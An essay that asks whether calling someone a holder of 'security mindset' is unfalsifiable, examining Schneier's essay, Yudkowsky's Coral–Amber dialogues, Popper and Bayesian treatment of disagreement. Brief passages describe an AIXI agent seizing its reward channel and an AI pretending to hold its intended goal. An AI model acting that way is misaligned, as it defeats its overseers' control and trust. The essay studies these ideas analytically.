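# Is the Claim That Some People Have Security Mindset Unfalsifiable?

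## What is being claimed when someone is said to have security mindset?

Security mindset is a term from computer security for the habit of asking how a system could fail, or how somebody could make it fail. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, have adopted the term. Some of them hold that a few people have this habit to an unusual degree, that most clever people do not, and that this is why the few can see flaws in a safety plan that others miss. Critics answer that this claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it, because its defenders can tell anyone who disagrees that he lacks the skill. Whether the critics are right depends on the exact claim, and some people who use the phrase claim much more than others.

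### Schneier's essay

The usual starting point is a short essay by Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security. Wired published it on March 20, 2008, as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, and it appeared on his own site five days later as *The Security Mindset* (Schneier 2008). In it, Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address was on the card. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

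Schneier says that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. He suspects that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than to teach the mindset, but a good part of his essay describes a course that tries to. Tadayoshi Kohno's students at the University of Washington wrote security reviews of everyday things, and one noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car when she gave only her last name. Schneier ends by saying that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to take an attacker's view. So he is making the fairly mild claim that the habit is uncommon and hard to teach, but that anyone can practice it. He supports this with anecdotes and professional opinion, and he does not discuss AI.

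In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten adds that a person with security mindset removes oddities that look harmless because he does not trust himself to foresee every consequence. In Felten's example, companies that did not want replies to their emails often put a made-up sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the misdirected mail, which included bank statements and information about military sites in Iraq. A clever engineer might have worked out this danger in advance, but on Felten's account a person with the mindset would not need to.

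### Yudkowsky's two levels

In November 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, published two fictional dialogues by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In them, Coral, a security professional, explains her trade to Amber, a philanthropist, and mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

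Coral begins by explaining why security is harder than ordinary debugging. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave, that is one in $10^{2300}$. Testing random inputs at a billion per second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program may go straight to one. She says the adversary matters less than the optimization, in which some process searches for exactly the states that the designer failed to imagine. Yudkowsky relies on this generalisation later, when the searching process is an AI.

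She then divides security mindset into two halves. The easier half, which she calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is guarding against errors in one's own assumptions. Yudkowsky says the division is his own and not Schneier's, but maintains that security professionals already mean both halves when they use the term.

Her example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the password file, so he puts the file in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is also somewhere on the machine, and the thief can take that too. One could encrypt the key and hide the second key elsewhere, and so on up to seven keys. This adds much less security than it seems to, because the chances of stealing the keys are not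 independent. A thief who has stolen the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and he can get the seventh the same way.

The better design stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the system hashes what he typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file still has nothing that the system will accept. The earlier measures all depended on nobody being able to read the file, and this design does not. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence, in case the hash has a secret weakness. In her view, a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and the skilled person tries to remove assumptions from that story.

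The example clearly shows a difference between the two designs, but it is weaker evidence for two kinds of thinker, since hashing passwords is textbook practice that a programmer can copy without any special talent. Amber raises a related objection, that she sees only a difference in cleverness. Coral grants that real-world categories are often fuzzy, but says the two designs still look to her like products of different kinds of thinking.

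### Why it matters for alignment proposals

An alignment proposal is a plan for making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including systems more capable than people. A recent example is Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). For the most capable systems, nobody can run the decisive test in advance, and Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure could also be the last. Somebody therefore has to judge the plan largely on paper, so it matters a great deal who is good at that.

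Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a wiki that explains alignment concepts, gives the standard illustration. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximize the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would control that channel and train the agent through it. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing the channel from them, and it would still be doing what the formula specifies. As in the SmartWater example, Hay looked for the way anyone could gain the most from the channel, whereas Hutter pictured people using it as he intended.

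The page also recommends a presumption of failure. A cryptographer has to find a design that withstands *every* feasible attack, which is harder to achieve and to confirm than finding a bridge design that stands up, and most new ciphers do break. Arbital extends the presumption to alignment, arguing that most earlier attempts have not been complete solutions. This seems a sensible rule for deciding where to put effort, but it makes individual skill harder to judge, because a person who calls every proposal flawed will usually be right if most proposals are flawed.

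### The claims inside the phrase

Anyone who says that a person has security mindset, in the alignment debate's sense, makes or assumes at least seven claims. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others. For example, if some people were far better than others at breaking ciphers, that would support the claim that a skill exists, but it wouldn't show whether the skill works on AI.

| Component claim | What would bear on it |
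|---|---|
| The skill exists | Whether the same people keep finding real flaws, across different systems |
| It is distinct from general intelligence and programming ability | How closely success at finding flaws follows measures of those two |
| It is rare | A count of the people who reach some stated level |
| It is hard to put into words or teach | Results before and after training |
| Holders recognise it better than others do | Their guesses about who has it, checked against results |
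| It carries over from software to AI | Whether good breakers of software also find real flaws in alignment proposals |
| Named people have it | Those people's own results |

In the rest of this report, the general claim is that such a skill exists, is rare, and differs from intelligence and programming ability. A personal claim is that a particular person has or lacks the skill. The general claim could be true even if a given personal claim is false. A personal claim depends on the skill existing, but not on it being rare.

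Coral makes the general claim in full in MIRI's second dialogue. She says the mindset seems to be a separate talent from the *g* factor (the statistical measure of general intelligence) and from programming ability, and that it is "rare on priors". Her main argument is that the Internet would be far more secure than it is if every bright programmer had the skill. She points to websites that require a mixture of capitals, digits and punctuation in a password instead of measuring how hard the password is to guess.

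This is not a strong inference, and the same dialogue contains a rival explanation. Coral says that companies commonly fix the bugs that show up in testing and ship products that are behind schedule without looking for the rest, and that this isn't the wrong decision when the software handles nothing valuable. Deadlines and incentives could therefore produce a good deal of insecure software even if the skill were common. Coral gives no estimate of how many people have the skill.

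The day after Schneier's essay appeared, the programmer Colin Percival published *Security is Mathematics* (2008), which agrees that the mindset exists but denies that it is peculiar to security people or hard to teach. Mathematics departments, he says, have taught it for centuries. His evidence is a second-year analysis course at Simon Fraser University, where a proof with one unwarranted assumption counted as wrong. The average on the first midterm was 29%, and three of about 40 students scored above 50%. But Percival also reports that people describe this as the course that decides who gets a mathematics degree. The course may have taught the habit or filtered for students who already had it, and his figures don't show which.

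Percival's argument also shows how easily people can argue about security mindset while meaning different things by it. He means the refusal to rely on an unproved assumption, which is close to Yudkowsky's harder half. Schneier's examples are about using a thing in a way its designer never considered. One commenter on Schneier's page objected that mathematical systems are usually closed and real security systems usually are not, so a trained mathematician can miss an attack that feels like cheating. Percival and the commenter could both be right, each about his own sense of the term. In the alignment debate, the phrase is also used for the thesis that intuitions from computer security are good guides to which alignment research will succeed. Someone could reject that thesis and still be excellent at finding flaws.

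Yudkowsky gives weight to both talent and training, so his position is less absolute than critics sometimes suggest. Coral calls the quality "not entirely effable" and doubts that everyone can acquire it. But she also says that talent comes in levels and benefits vastly from training and practice, and that people who fail to take an adversary's view may be held back by some instinctive "political off-switch" rather than a lack of innate ability. She urges underconfident readers to try, and offers an exercise in which they write down the story on which a system's safety rests, then replace every hopeful phrase with a neutral fact. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two beliefs: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning about $10^{15}$ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess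 is below one in a thousand. The limit on guesses depends in turn on attackers making one attempt per second on each connection, for less than a month, over fewer than 300,000 connections, which multiplies out to a little under a trillion. A stranger could check each of these numbers. Coral admits she is "wildly guessing" that the exercise trains the deeper skill.

Coral also says that people with the mindset can notice when others lack it, whereas an ordinary paranoid would struggle to tell the difference, and so would struggle to hire a competent adviser. She compares this to company heads who have no taste in design and so cannot tell which designers are good. The safer project she imagines has a leader whom Bruce Schneier has vouched for. It is reasonable to want an expert to vouch for the leader, but an outsider still has to work out which expert to trust.

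The analogy with AI rests on the point about optimization. Coral proposes that the same caution applies wherever a complex system has to stay robust while something searches hard through its possible states. Arbital concedes that there is a large difference, because a correctly built AI is not an adversary, and that the first line of defence is to build one that does not want to cause harm. A commenter on that page accepts the analogy for a system that pursues the stated goal too well, as AIXI does, but finds no defence of it for the worry that training toward one goal may produce a system with another. Yudkowsky replies that such an AI may pretend to have the intended goal, so its makers again need a cryptographer's caution about the holes they have not found. That is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't establish that the people who are best at finding holes in software will be best at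 finding them in AI.

Claims that a particular person has security mindset vary widely in strength. Felten says Schneier has it "in spades", but nothing in his argument depends on this. Much more depends on what Yudkowsky (2022) says about himself in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that he noticed the lethal difficulties without anyone arguing him into it, that this ability is opaque to him, that he does not know how to train it into others, and that it "probably relates to 'security mindset'". He adds that he can instantly point out gaping holes in every candidate plan. He also says that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction.

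Yudkowsky's own hedge, "probably", matters because the ability he describes is narrower than Schneier's. It is the ability to see, unprompted, why plans for aligning an AI would fail. A reader could accept that Yudkowsky has security mindset in Schneier's sense and still question whether he has this narrower ability. Even if he does, any particular verdict of his could be wrong, much as Coral allows that people with security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems.

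## What makes a claim self-sealing, and does this one fit?

The charge of unfalsifiability goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought a scientific theory must be falsifiable. This means that some possible observation would contradict it, even if no one ever makes that observation. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by a particular amount, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 might have found that it didn't. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Freud and Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child, and complained that either theory could explain both men equally well.

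Popper judged Marx more kindly because he thought that Marx's original theory made real predictions and became pseudoscience only when some of its defenders rescued it with ad hoc revisions. So people who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean that it has no testable content, in which case nobody could refute it however fairly its holders argued. Or they may mean that it has testable content but its holders protect it from refutation, for instance by explaining away each bad result after the fact. In that case, other people can still test the claim themselves.

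Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, distinguish two ways a belief system can be protected from refutation. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the belief system, while an epistemic defense mechanism is part of the system's own structure. Conspiracy theories show how this protection can be built in. If a newspaper investigates and finds no plot, the believer can say that the newspaper must be in on it. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) points out that this reply follows from the logic of the theory, so it is more than a lame excuse. Anyone who believes in a sufficiently powerful conspiracy should expect investigators to find nothing.

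According to *A contextualist solution to the demarcation problem*, philosophers have mostly concluded that single criteria such as Popper's are too rigid to separate science from everything else. This matters little here, because we can ask what would count against the claim that some people have security mindset without deciding whether it is a scientific theory.

Logic teachers, including Robert Fogelin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in their textbook, call an argument self-sealing if its holder has set it up so that nothing could refute it. The University of Idaho's *Self-Sealing Arguments* (1999), a handout for a philosophy course, lists four ways of doing this. The holder can dismiss every possible objection, which the handout calls universal discounting. He can "go upstairs", treating an objection as a sign that the objector isn't yet able to understand, or even as proof that the argument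 is right. He can seal by definition, making a substantive claim and then quietly redefining a key word so that the claim cannot be false. Or he can rely on words such as "true" and "enough". For example, someone who says that hard work always leads to success can answer any counterexample by saying that the person didn't work hard enough.

A true theory would also survive every test, so surviving them doesn't show that a claim is self-sealing. The difference, according to the University of Idaho, is that someone who holds an ordinary theory can say which results would have counted against it.

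Yudkowsky's two 2017 dialogues are a good place to apply the list. He wrote both Amber's lines and Coral's, so the dialogues show which objections he thought worth raising and what he considered an answer.

### Does Coral dismiss every objection?

Coral partly agrees when Amber says that extra lines of defence also improve security, and she accepts Amber's point that attackers still break into operating systems that people with security mindset designed. She is much less willing to change her mind about how rare the skill is.

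In MIRI's second dialogue, Amber finds it hard to believe that so many successful people lack security mindset and can't even pick an adviser who has it. Coral replies that Amber is confusing social status with one particular ability, and that Amber can check this for herself by looking at login pages that require a punctuation mark in the password. Coral infers from such a page that nobody near the company had both the knowledge and the standing to tell the chief executive it was embarrassing. She adds that perhaps somebody did tell him and he took offence, or the chief technology officer saw the critic as a political threat and removed them.

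In that second possibility, the company did have access to a skilled person. If companies with and without such a person can end up with the same login page, the page is weak evidence of how many skilled people there are. It is better evidence of a different problem, that companies fail to act on the skill.

Coral's treatment of founders leaves room for evidence that a founder has security mindset. Mr. Topaz, who runs a company building drones that buy and sell goods, shows no worry about security, and she concludes that he lacks the skill. She says the same of another sort of founder, who talks gravely about security and shows investors a slide of thirty-six forbidden passwords. Popper's complaint about Freud and Adler seems to fit, since she treats both unconcern and concern as symptoms. But she also says that a skilled person would measure how hard a password is to guess, so a founder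 who did that would count as evidence of the skill.

A more serious difficulty comes from her claim that people with the mindset can notice when others lack it, while an ordinary paranoid would struggle to tell the difference. Together with her view that nobody can fully express the skill in words, this implies that many intelligent people will deny there is anything to see, so a believer should expect their denial. In Boudry and Braeckman's terms, this is a defense mechanism, because it is part of the theory rather than a later addition meant to save it from a bad result.

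The claim could still be true. A weak chess player often can't see why a grandmaster rejects a move, even when the grandmaster is right. But the weak player can try the move and see why it loses. Coral and Amber have no comparable test to settle their disagreements. Whether Coral can treat disagreement as evidence that someone lacks security mindset therefore depends on how often people who have it also disagree with her.

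### Going upstairs

Early in MIRI's first dialogue, Amber says she sees no qualitative line between hiding an encryption key and hashing the passwords. Coral answers that even after she explains the difference, it's possible "you won't get it". She compares herself to a mathematician who explains why one route to a proof looks more promising than another. The listener nods along but doesn't become a mathematician.

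On its own, the warning would be a clear case of going upstairs. But Coral then gives the explanation, with the argument about seven keys, and Amber follows it well enough to say herself that seven keys would be silly. So the warning does not replace an argument. But if Amber had listened to the whole explanation and still disagreed, the warning would have given Coral a ready reason to discount her.

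Later in the same dialogue, Coral attributes a disagreement about AI to the doubter's type of mind. Yudkowsky steps out of character to recall a conversation about measuring how fast an AI system improves itself, so that it would not improve greatly overnight with no humans involved. The other person doubted that an AI would gain power that quickly. Yudkowsky replied that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to approve, so that nobody would have to guess the speed and safety would not depend on whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. Amber says that guarding against this still seems unreasonable to her, and supposes that this "marks me as a merely ordinary paranoid". Coral says "Indeed", and explains that security professionals worry about edge cases that would not alarm an ordinary paranoid.

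Yudkowsky's engineering argument is good, and it doesn't depend on diagnosing the people who disagree. A person could agree that a design that is safe at any speed is better, other things being equal, and still think the scenario too unlikely to justify much expense. That judgement about probability and cost may be a bad one, but calling the person an ordinary paranoid doesn't show that it is.

Amber asks Coral how she knows that she is one of the rare people with deep security mindset, and whether her high opinion of herself might be due to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overrate their ability at it. Coral says this reminds her to give another caution. Some innocents will never believe that they lack a talent for paranoia, she says, but some anxious and underconfident readers may fail to develop a talent they really have. She advises anyone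 who thinks they can feel the difference between deep and shallow ideas to try now and then to produce ideas that feel deep.

This advice may be kind, but it doesn't answer Amber's question, which was about Coral rather than her readers. Coral offers readers a feeling of depth as the test, when Amber wanted to know whether anyone should trust such a feeling. When Amber objects that overconfident people will take encouragement from this, Coral says that they will be overconfident anyway. She adds that a person who worries more about overrating himself than underrating himself probably has "an emotional issue". Here she again explains a worry by the psychology of the person who has it, and she gives little separate argument that the worry is mistaken.

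Coral is a security professional, so the obvious answer was to name systems she had broken, or systems of hers that had held up. Yudkowsky wrote the objection into the dialogue but didn't have her give that answer.

Coral is more careful elsewhere. When Amber fails at the exercise of restating a safety story in neutral facts, she says she must not be good enough. Someone determined to make the claim self-sealing would have agreed, but Coral replies "Not yet, anyway". She says Amber may never be good enough, but nobody knows that, and Amber shouldn't assume it from one failure.

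### Definitions, and the word "real"

The boldest claim in the dialogues is that people without security mindset "always fail at security if the system is at all complex". A defender could easily make this claim self-sealing by adjusting its definitions. Suppose a programmer who Coral thinks lacks security mindset builds a complex system that stays secure for years. The defender can say that he must have had security mindset after all, or that the system wasn't really complex. If people accept either reply, the claim becomes true whatever happens, and it no longer helps anyone choose whom to hire.

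Coral never makes this move in the two dialogues, but she comes close when she discusses the login pages. She says the companies behind them either didn't think to consult a real professional or looked for one and found an "empty suit". So if a company did hire a security consultant and still has the silly password rule, she can call the consultant an empty suit. Her "real" works here much as "true" does on the University of Idaho's list.

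Coral's verdict on Topaz is similarly loose. She says he seems to lack ordinary paranoia, or else has the capacity but doesn't feel passionate about applying it to his drones. If he lacks the ability, he needs replacing, but if he just isn't using it, a frightening demonstration might change that. If Topaz turned out to be excellent at finding holes in other people's software, Coral could keep her conclusion by saying that he wasn't applying the ability to his drones.

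Coral uses the phrase "security mindset" itself more consistently than critics might expect. The phrase "true security mindset" is Amber's. Coral mostly says "full", meaning both halves together, and she doesn't mind if Amber calls the deeper half "deep security".

Other people use the term more loosely. *Security Mindset*, a topic page on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum LessWrong, describes the ability to build a tight argument that a system is secure, and distinguishes it from the mindset for finding security holes. Both abilities can go by the same name, so a person can earn a reputation for one and be deferred to on the other. Boudry and Braeckman describe how a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of his theory, which they call a motte and bailey, a term from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. The bailey is the claim he wants to make but can barely defend, and the motte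 is the safer claim he retreats to when challenged. For security mindset, the motte would be that some people are better than others at noticing how things fail. The bailey would be that a particular person's verdict on an alignment proposal should outweigh everyone else's. The dialogues don't make that switch covertly, but anyone who defends a particular person's verdict with evidence for the modest claim is making it.

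The best remedy for words that make a claim self-sealing is in MIRI's first dialogue. Coral, who is teaching Amber to write down a safety story, rejects the phrases "too hard" to guess and "high-enough entropy" because both depend on what the speaker wants to happen. When Amber tries "sufficient", Coral tells her that a synonym won't do and that she has to use different concepts. The phrase "has the full security mindset" would benefit from the same treatment. In neutral language, it might become a testable prediction that this person, shown twenty designs of which ten later broke, would pick out at least eight of the ten and wrongly condemn no more than two of the others.

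### Where Coral could turn out to be wrong

The case against Topaz rests on conduct that an observer with no opinion about security mindset could record, as well as his failure to agree with Coral. His company has no security plan, and people there plan to start thinking about security once they have a working prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber asks whether somebody might trick the drones into handing out money, he says that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Coral takes this as evidence that he imagines only how the system behaves when it works as intended. She calls her verdict "a hell of a good guess", and acknowledges that she hasn't met Topaz and that Amber may have misrepresented him.

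She also makes numerical claims. She says a project that takes security seriously in a new area will take at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, than a careless project with the same people and resources. This is more about working methods than talent, but matched pairs of projects in which the careful team finished sooner would count against it. And she says that thinking this way gives a system a chance of lasting more than 24 hours before it is broken. That makes "always fail" more specific, since a complex system built by a team without such a person should be broken almost at once.

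To check this, an investigator would have to decide who lacks the mindset before looking at whose systems were breached. Coral gives an example that would help with the easier half of the skill. An amateur invents a cipher called Fast XOR, which repeats a password along the length of a message and combines the two bit by bit. She calls it incredibly terrible. Asked what could go wrong, the inventor may say that a user could lose the password and never recover the data, because the encryption is so strong. He can't take the view of someone who wants the cipher to break. Coral compares this to failing an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person has to state his opponents' case well enough to pass for one of them.

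An examiner could turn this into a real test by asking designers to predict which flaws a hostile reviewer will report, then comparing their predictions with the review. That test would measure ordinary paranoia, but Coral offers nothing as concrete for the deeper half, where she relies on a sense that some ideas are deep. Yet she calls the deeper half rare and thinks a project like Topaz's needs it.

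### Maxwell's complaint and the reply

Some readers objected at the time. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, wrote in a 2017 LessWrong comment on MIRI's first dialogue that the evidence for an innate quality seemed thin. The exam scores in his class had formed a single hump, and he argued that one might expect two if people simply have the ability or lack it. This is weak evidence, because an exam mostly tests what the course taught, and a talent that one person in a hundred has wouldn't make a visible second hump in a class of ordinary size. But it does bear on the claim, and Maxwell treated the claim as one that exam scores could count against.

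He also addressed the password rules, Coral's main evidence. He pointed out that a server receives only the password, not the process that generated it, so it can't determine whether "aaaaaaaaaa" came from a program that picks letters and digits at random. Checking for a digit is far easier, and may help people who would otherwise choose "password". Most companies also have little financial reason to care about the security of their login pages, whereas a drone company could lose its money to swindlers. Coral can't draw conclusions about the drones from the login pages without assuming that security doesn't improve as the stakes rise. This argument about incentives is probably the best in the exchange, since it explains the insecure websites without supposing that anyone lacks a special talent.

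In a comment on MIRI's second dialogue, Maxwell argued that if security mindset is innate, the dialogue's author, Yudkowsky, must lack it. He wrote that Yudkowsky's own institute had set out to develop a self-improving AI without regard for safety, and that Yudkowsky hadn't seen at once why safety mattered. Someone born with the mindset would have had it then. When another commenter objected that the mindset doesn't protect anyone from all errors, Maxwell said he had meant a reductio ad absurdum of what the dialogue seemed to imply. The argument fails as a claim about Yudkowsky, because Coral says that talent benefits vastly from training, and a person may acquire in his thirties what he lacked at twenty. It has some force as a reductio. If someone with the skill can make a mistake that large, a single error doesn't show whether a person has it, and anyone who wants to say who does needs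 to count successes and failures over many cases.

Maxwell himself made a personal claim when he wrote that the post read like the work of someone without security mindset, who hadn't considered that it might do harm. A respondent who had discussed the post with Yudkowsky and others beforehand took this as a prediction and reported that it was false. Maxwell said he was glad to hear it. Personal claims should be open to this kind of correction, which here took two comments.

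The same respondent agreed with Maxwell that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence that security mindset is often untrainable. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to bring the hypothesis to readers' attention and state his own current model, without defending it in detail. This concession covers only the claim about training, but it changes the complaint from unfalsifiability to lack of evidence, and a hypothesis can lack evidence and still be falsifiable.

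Maxwell had also asked Yudkowsky for a judgment that would make the claim less self-sealing. He wrote that PayPal succeeded largely because it learned to fight fraud, though its founders hadn't known at the start that fraud would be their problem. He asked whether Yudkowsky, having read the company's story, would say that its co-founder Max Levchin has security mindset. An answer that relied only on PayPal's success would make the claim true by definition. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter who agreed with Coral that secure software needs security-minded leaders from the start volunteered Apple's iOS as a counterexample, because it had become more secure than he ever expected. He, at least, treated the claim as one that evidence could count against.

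### Which of the claims can anyone test?

The dialogues leave two of the phrase's seven claims almost entirely open to refutation. The first is that the skill is separable from general intelligence and programming ability, which Coral calls "an observational fact". A study in which success at finding flaws closely followed those two measures would contradict her. The second is that the skill exists, which would be false if nobody found flaws more reliably than anyone else across different systems. The claim that the skill is rare is harder to test, because nobody can count the people with "full" security mindset until someone defines what level qualifies.

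The claim that security mindset is hard to teach is testable, but it is easy to shield from contrary evidence because Coral attributes the skill to both talent and training. If a student improves, a defender can say he had the talent all along, and if he doesn't, that he never had it. An instructor could prevent this by asking the defender to say which students have the talent before the course begins. The claim that people with security mindset recognise one another has a similar weakness, because the natural judges of their guesses are others who have it. But anyone can check those guesses against results.

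The claim that the skill carries over from software to AI also has content, though the dialogues support it mainly by analogy, and Amber's doubt about the millisecond ends with her being labeled. Coral's claim that she has the skill herself is the most protected from refutation. When Amber asks how she knows she has it, Coral mentions no result that could have shown she lacks it. An outsider with a list of her past verdicts and what then happened to the systems could still check.

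## When is it reasonable to take disagreement as a sign that the critic lacks the skill?

It is sometimes plainly reasonable to take disagreement as a sign that the critic lacks the skill. If a man insists that Fast XOR is unbreakable, a cryptographer can conclude that he knows little about ciphers, because she has strong grounds for thinking it breakable and knows that competent people hardly ever dispute this. Both conditions are open to doubt in an argument about an alignment proposal. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets us work out how much that matters. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if a belief were true with how often it would turn up if the belief were false.

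### One dissenter

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that an alignment proposal will fail. She thinks 20% of potential commenters have the skill of telling which proposals will fail. She expects those people to judge correctly 90% of the time, and everyone else to do no better than chance. Then someone she knows nothing about says the proposal will work.

The easiest way to apply the rule is to imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The proposal fails in 800 of them, and in 160 of those the speaker has the skill. Skilled speakers are wrong a tenth of the time, so 16 of the 160 say the proposal will work. Half of the 640 unskilled speakers, or 320, also say it will work. The same arithmetic gives the other row.

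| | Skilled, says "it will work" | Unskilled, says "it will work" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal fails (800 cases) | 16 | 320 | 336 |
| Proposal works (200 cases) | 36 | 80 | 116 |
| Total | 52 | 400 | 452 |

The reviewer now knows that she is in one of the 452 cases where the speaker says "it will work". He has the skill in 52 of them, or 11.5%, down from 20%, so his disagreement is evidence that he lacks it. But the proposal fails in only 336 of the 452, so her confidence that it will fail must also drop, from 80% to about 74%. Both figures come from the same table, so she has no grounds to accept one and reject the other.

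A listener learns nothing from the opinion of an unskilled speaker, who is as likely to say "it will work" about a bad proposal as about a good one. She has to change her estimate only because the speaker might be skilled, and skilled speakers say it nine times as often about good proposals as about bad ones.

Someone who follows the self-sealing rule lowers the critic's chance of having the skill to 11.5% but leaves her own confidence at 80%. After one critic, she is only six points too confident, which would rarely change a decision. But if he had agreed with her, the same arithmetic would have raised her confidence to 85% and his chance of having the skill to 27%. A reviewer who becomes more confident when people agree, but not less confident when they disagree, can predict before hearing any opinions that her confidence will rise on average.

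### Ten dissenters, or one critic ten times

For several speakers it is easier to use odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and each dissenter multiplies the odds by the same fraction:

$$\text{new odds of failure} = 4 \times \frac{0.42}{0.58} \approx 2.9$$

Here 0.42 is the chance of hearing "it will work" if the proposal fails (336 out of 800), and 0.58 is the chance of hearing it if the proposal works (116 out of 200). Odds of 2.9 to 1 are equivalent to the 74% from before. After hearing from five dissenters who reached their views independently, the reviewer should put the chance that the proposal fails at 44%, and after ten, at about 14%.

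By then, each of the ten has a 27% chance of having the skill, up from the 20% she gave them before anyone spoke, so their dissent now counts in favor of their skill. Under these assumptions, dissent counts against a critic's skill only while everything else she knows makes failure more likely than not. The self-sealing reviewer is still at 80% and has judged each of the ten to be probably unskilled.

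Critics can also misuse this calculation by citing ten eminent people who think the proposal will work and leaving out those who think it will fail. The calculation assumes that only ten people spoke and that all of them disagreed with the reviewer. Each person who agrees with her cancels one dissenter, so if ten people say the proposal will work and ten say it will fail, she should stay at 80%.

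The result is very different if a single critic disagrees with her about ten separate proposals, each of which she had thought 80% likely to fail. The chance that he has the skill falls to about one in 2,800, and her confidence that each proposal will fail returns to almost exactly 80%. So repeated disagreement from the same person can justify her in discounting him, but only if the disagreements are about separate questions. If she rejects all ten proposals for one general reason, and he rejects that reason, their ten disagreements count as only one.

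### What the result depends on

A reviewer who wants to keep more of her 80% can question the assumptions, and some changes help her a great deal.

| Changed assumption | Confidence in failure after one dissenter | After ten | Chance that a lone dissenter has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 14% | 11.5% |
| Only 2% of people have the skill | 79% | 74% | 1% |
| There is a one in ten chance that all ten are repeating a single opinion | 74% | 73% | 11.5% |
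| People without the skill say "it will work" 80% of the time, whatever the proposal | 76% | 31% | 7.5% |
| People without the skill say "it will fail" 80% of the time, whatever the proposal | 68% | 1% | 24.5% |
| People without the skill are right only 40% of the time | 80% | 80% | 10.4% |

I find the third row the most surprising. Ten people who mostly toss coins would rarely all agree by chance, so their unanimity makes it about 98% likely that they share a source. The drop to 14% is therefore justified only by strong evidence that the dissenters are independent.

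If people without the skill tend to be optimistic, a critic's belief that a proposal will work is weaker evidence that it will and stronger evidence that the critic lacks the skill. In a community where most people are pessimistic, the unskilled mostly repeat that view, so someone who says a proposal will work is more likely than average to have the skill. Which way unskilled people lean is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between an AI company and a forum of worried readers.

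In the table, the self-sealing rule gives the right answer only in the last row. That case requires unskilled people to do worse than a coin toss by just enough to cancel out what the skilled people know. Someone could believe this about alignment, but they would need evidence for it, as they would for each of the other changes.

Defenders of the general claim are most likely to rely on the assumption that the skill is rare, which does protect the reviewer's verdict from her critics' disagreement but also applies to her. Suppose that she began at even odds and reached 80% purely by her own judgment. Under the original assumptions, she must have been 75% sure that she has the skill. If she had given herself the same 20% chance of having it that she gives strangers, her verdict would have justified only 58% confidence. She could instead get to 80% from a base rate, by pointing out that most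 earlier proposals failed, but then her confidence wouldn't depend on any special ability. If she relies on her own judgment, she needs a good reason to think that she is one of the few people with the skill.

### May the disputed verdict count against the critic?

In these calculations the reviewer's own opinion of the proposal lowered her opinion of the critic. Philosophers disagree about when someone may do that. David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence, which says that when I decide how much weight to give another person's belief about a claim, I shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led me to my own. The principle rules out the argument "the proposal will fail, he says it won't, so he is wrong and I needn't listen", which an amateur could use to dismiss any number of experts.

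The Bayesian reviewer respects Independence where it matters most. When she moved from 80% to 74%, she weighed the critic's opinion using the 20% chance of having the skill that she had given him before she knew what he would say. If she had first lowered that chance to 11.5% because he disagreed, and then used the lower figure to weigh his opinion, she would have stopped at 77%. That would have been a mistake, because it counts her own verdict twice.

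Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar position with a different argument. On his view, my confidence that I am right should match the chance I would have given myself, before thinking the issue through, of being right if the other person and I disagreed in these circumstances. For two people of equal ability this is 50%, so he calls it the equal weight view. For the reviewer it is again 74%, if she could have expected her verdicts to be right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the critic's.

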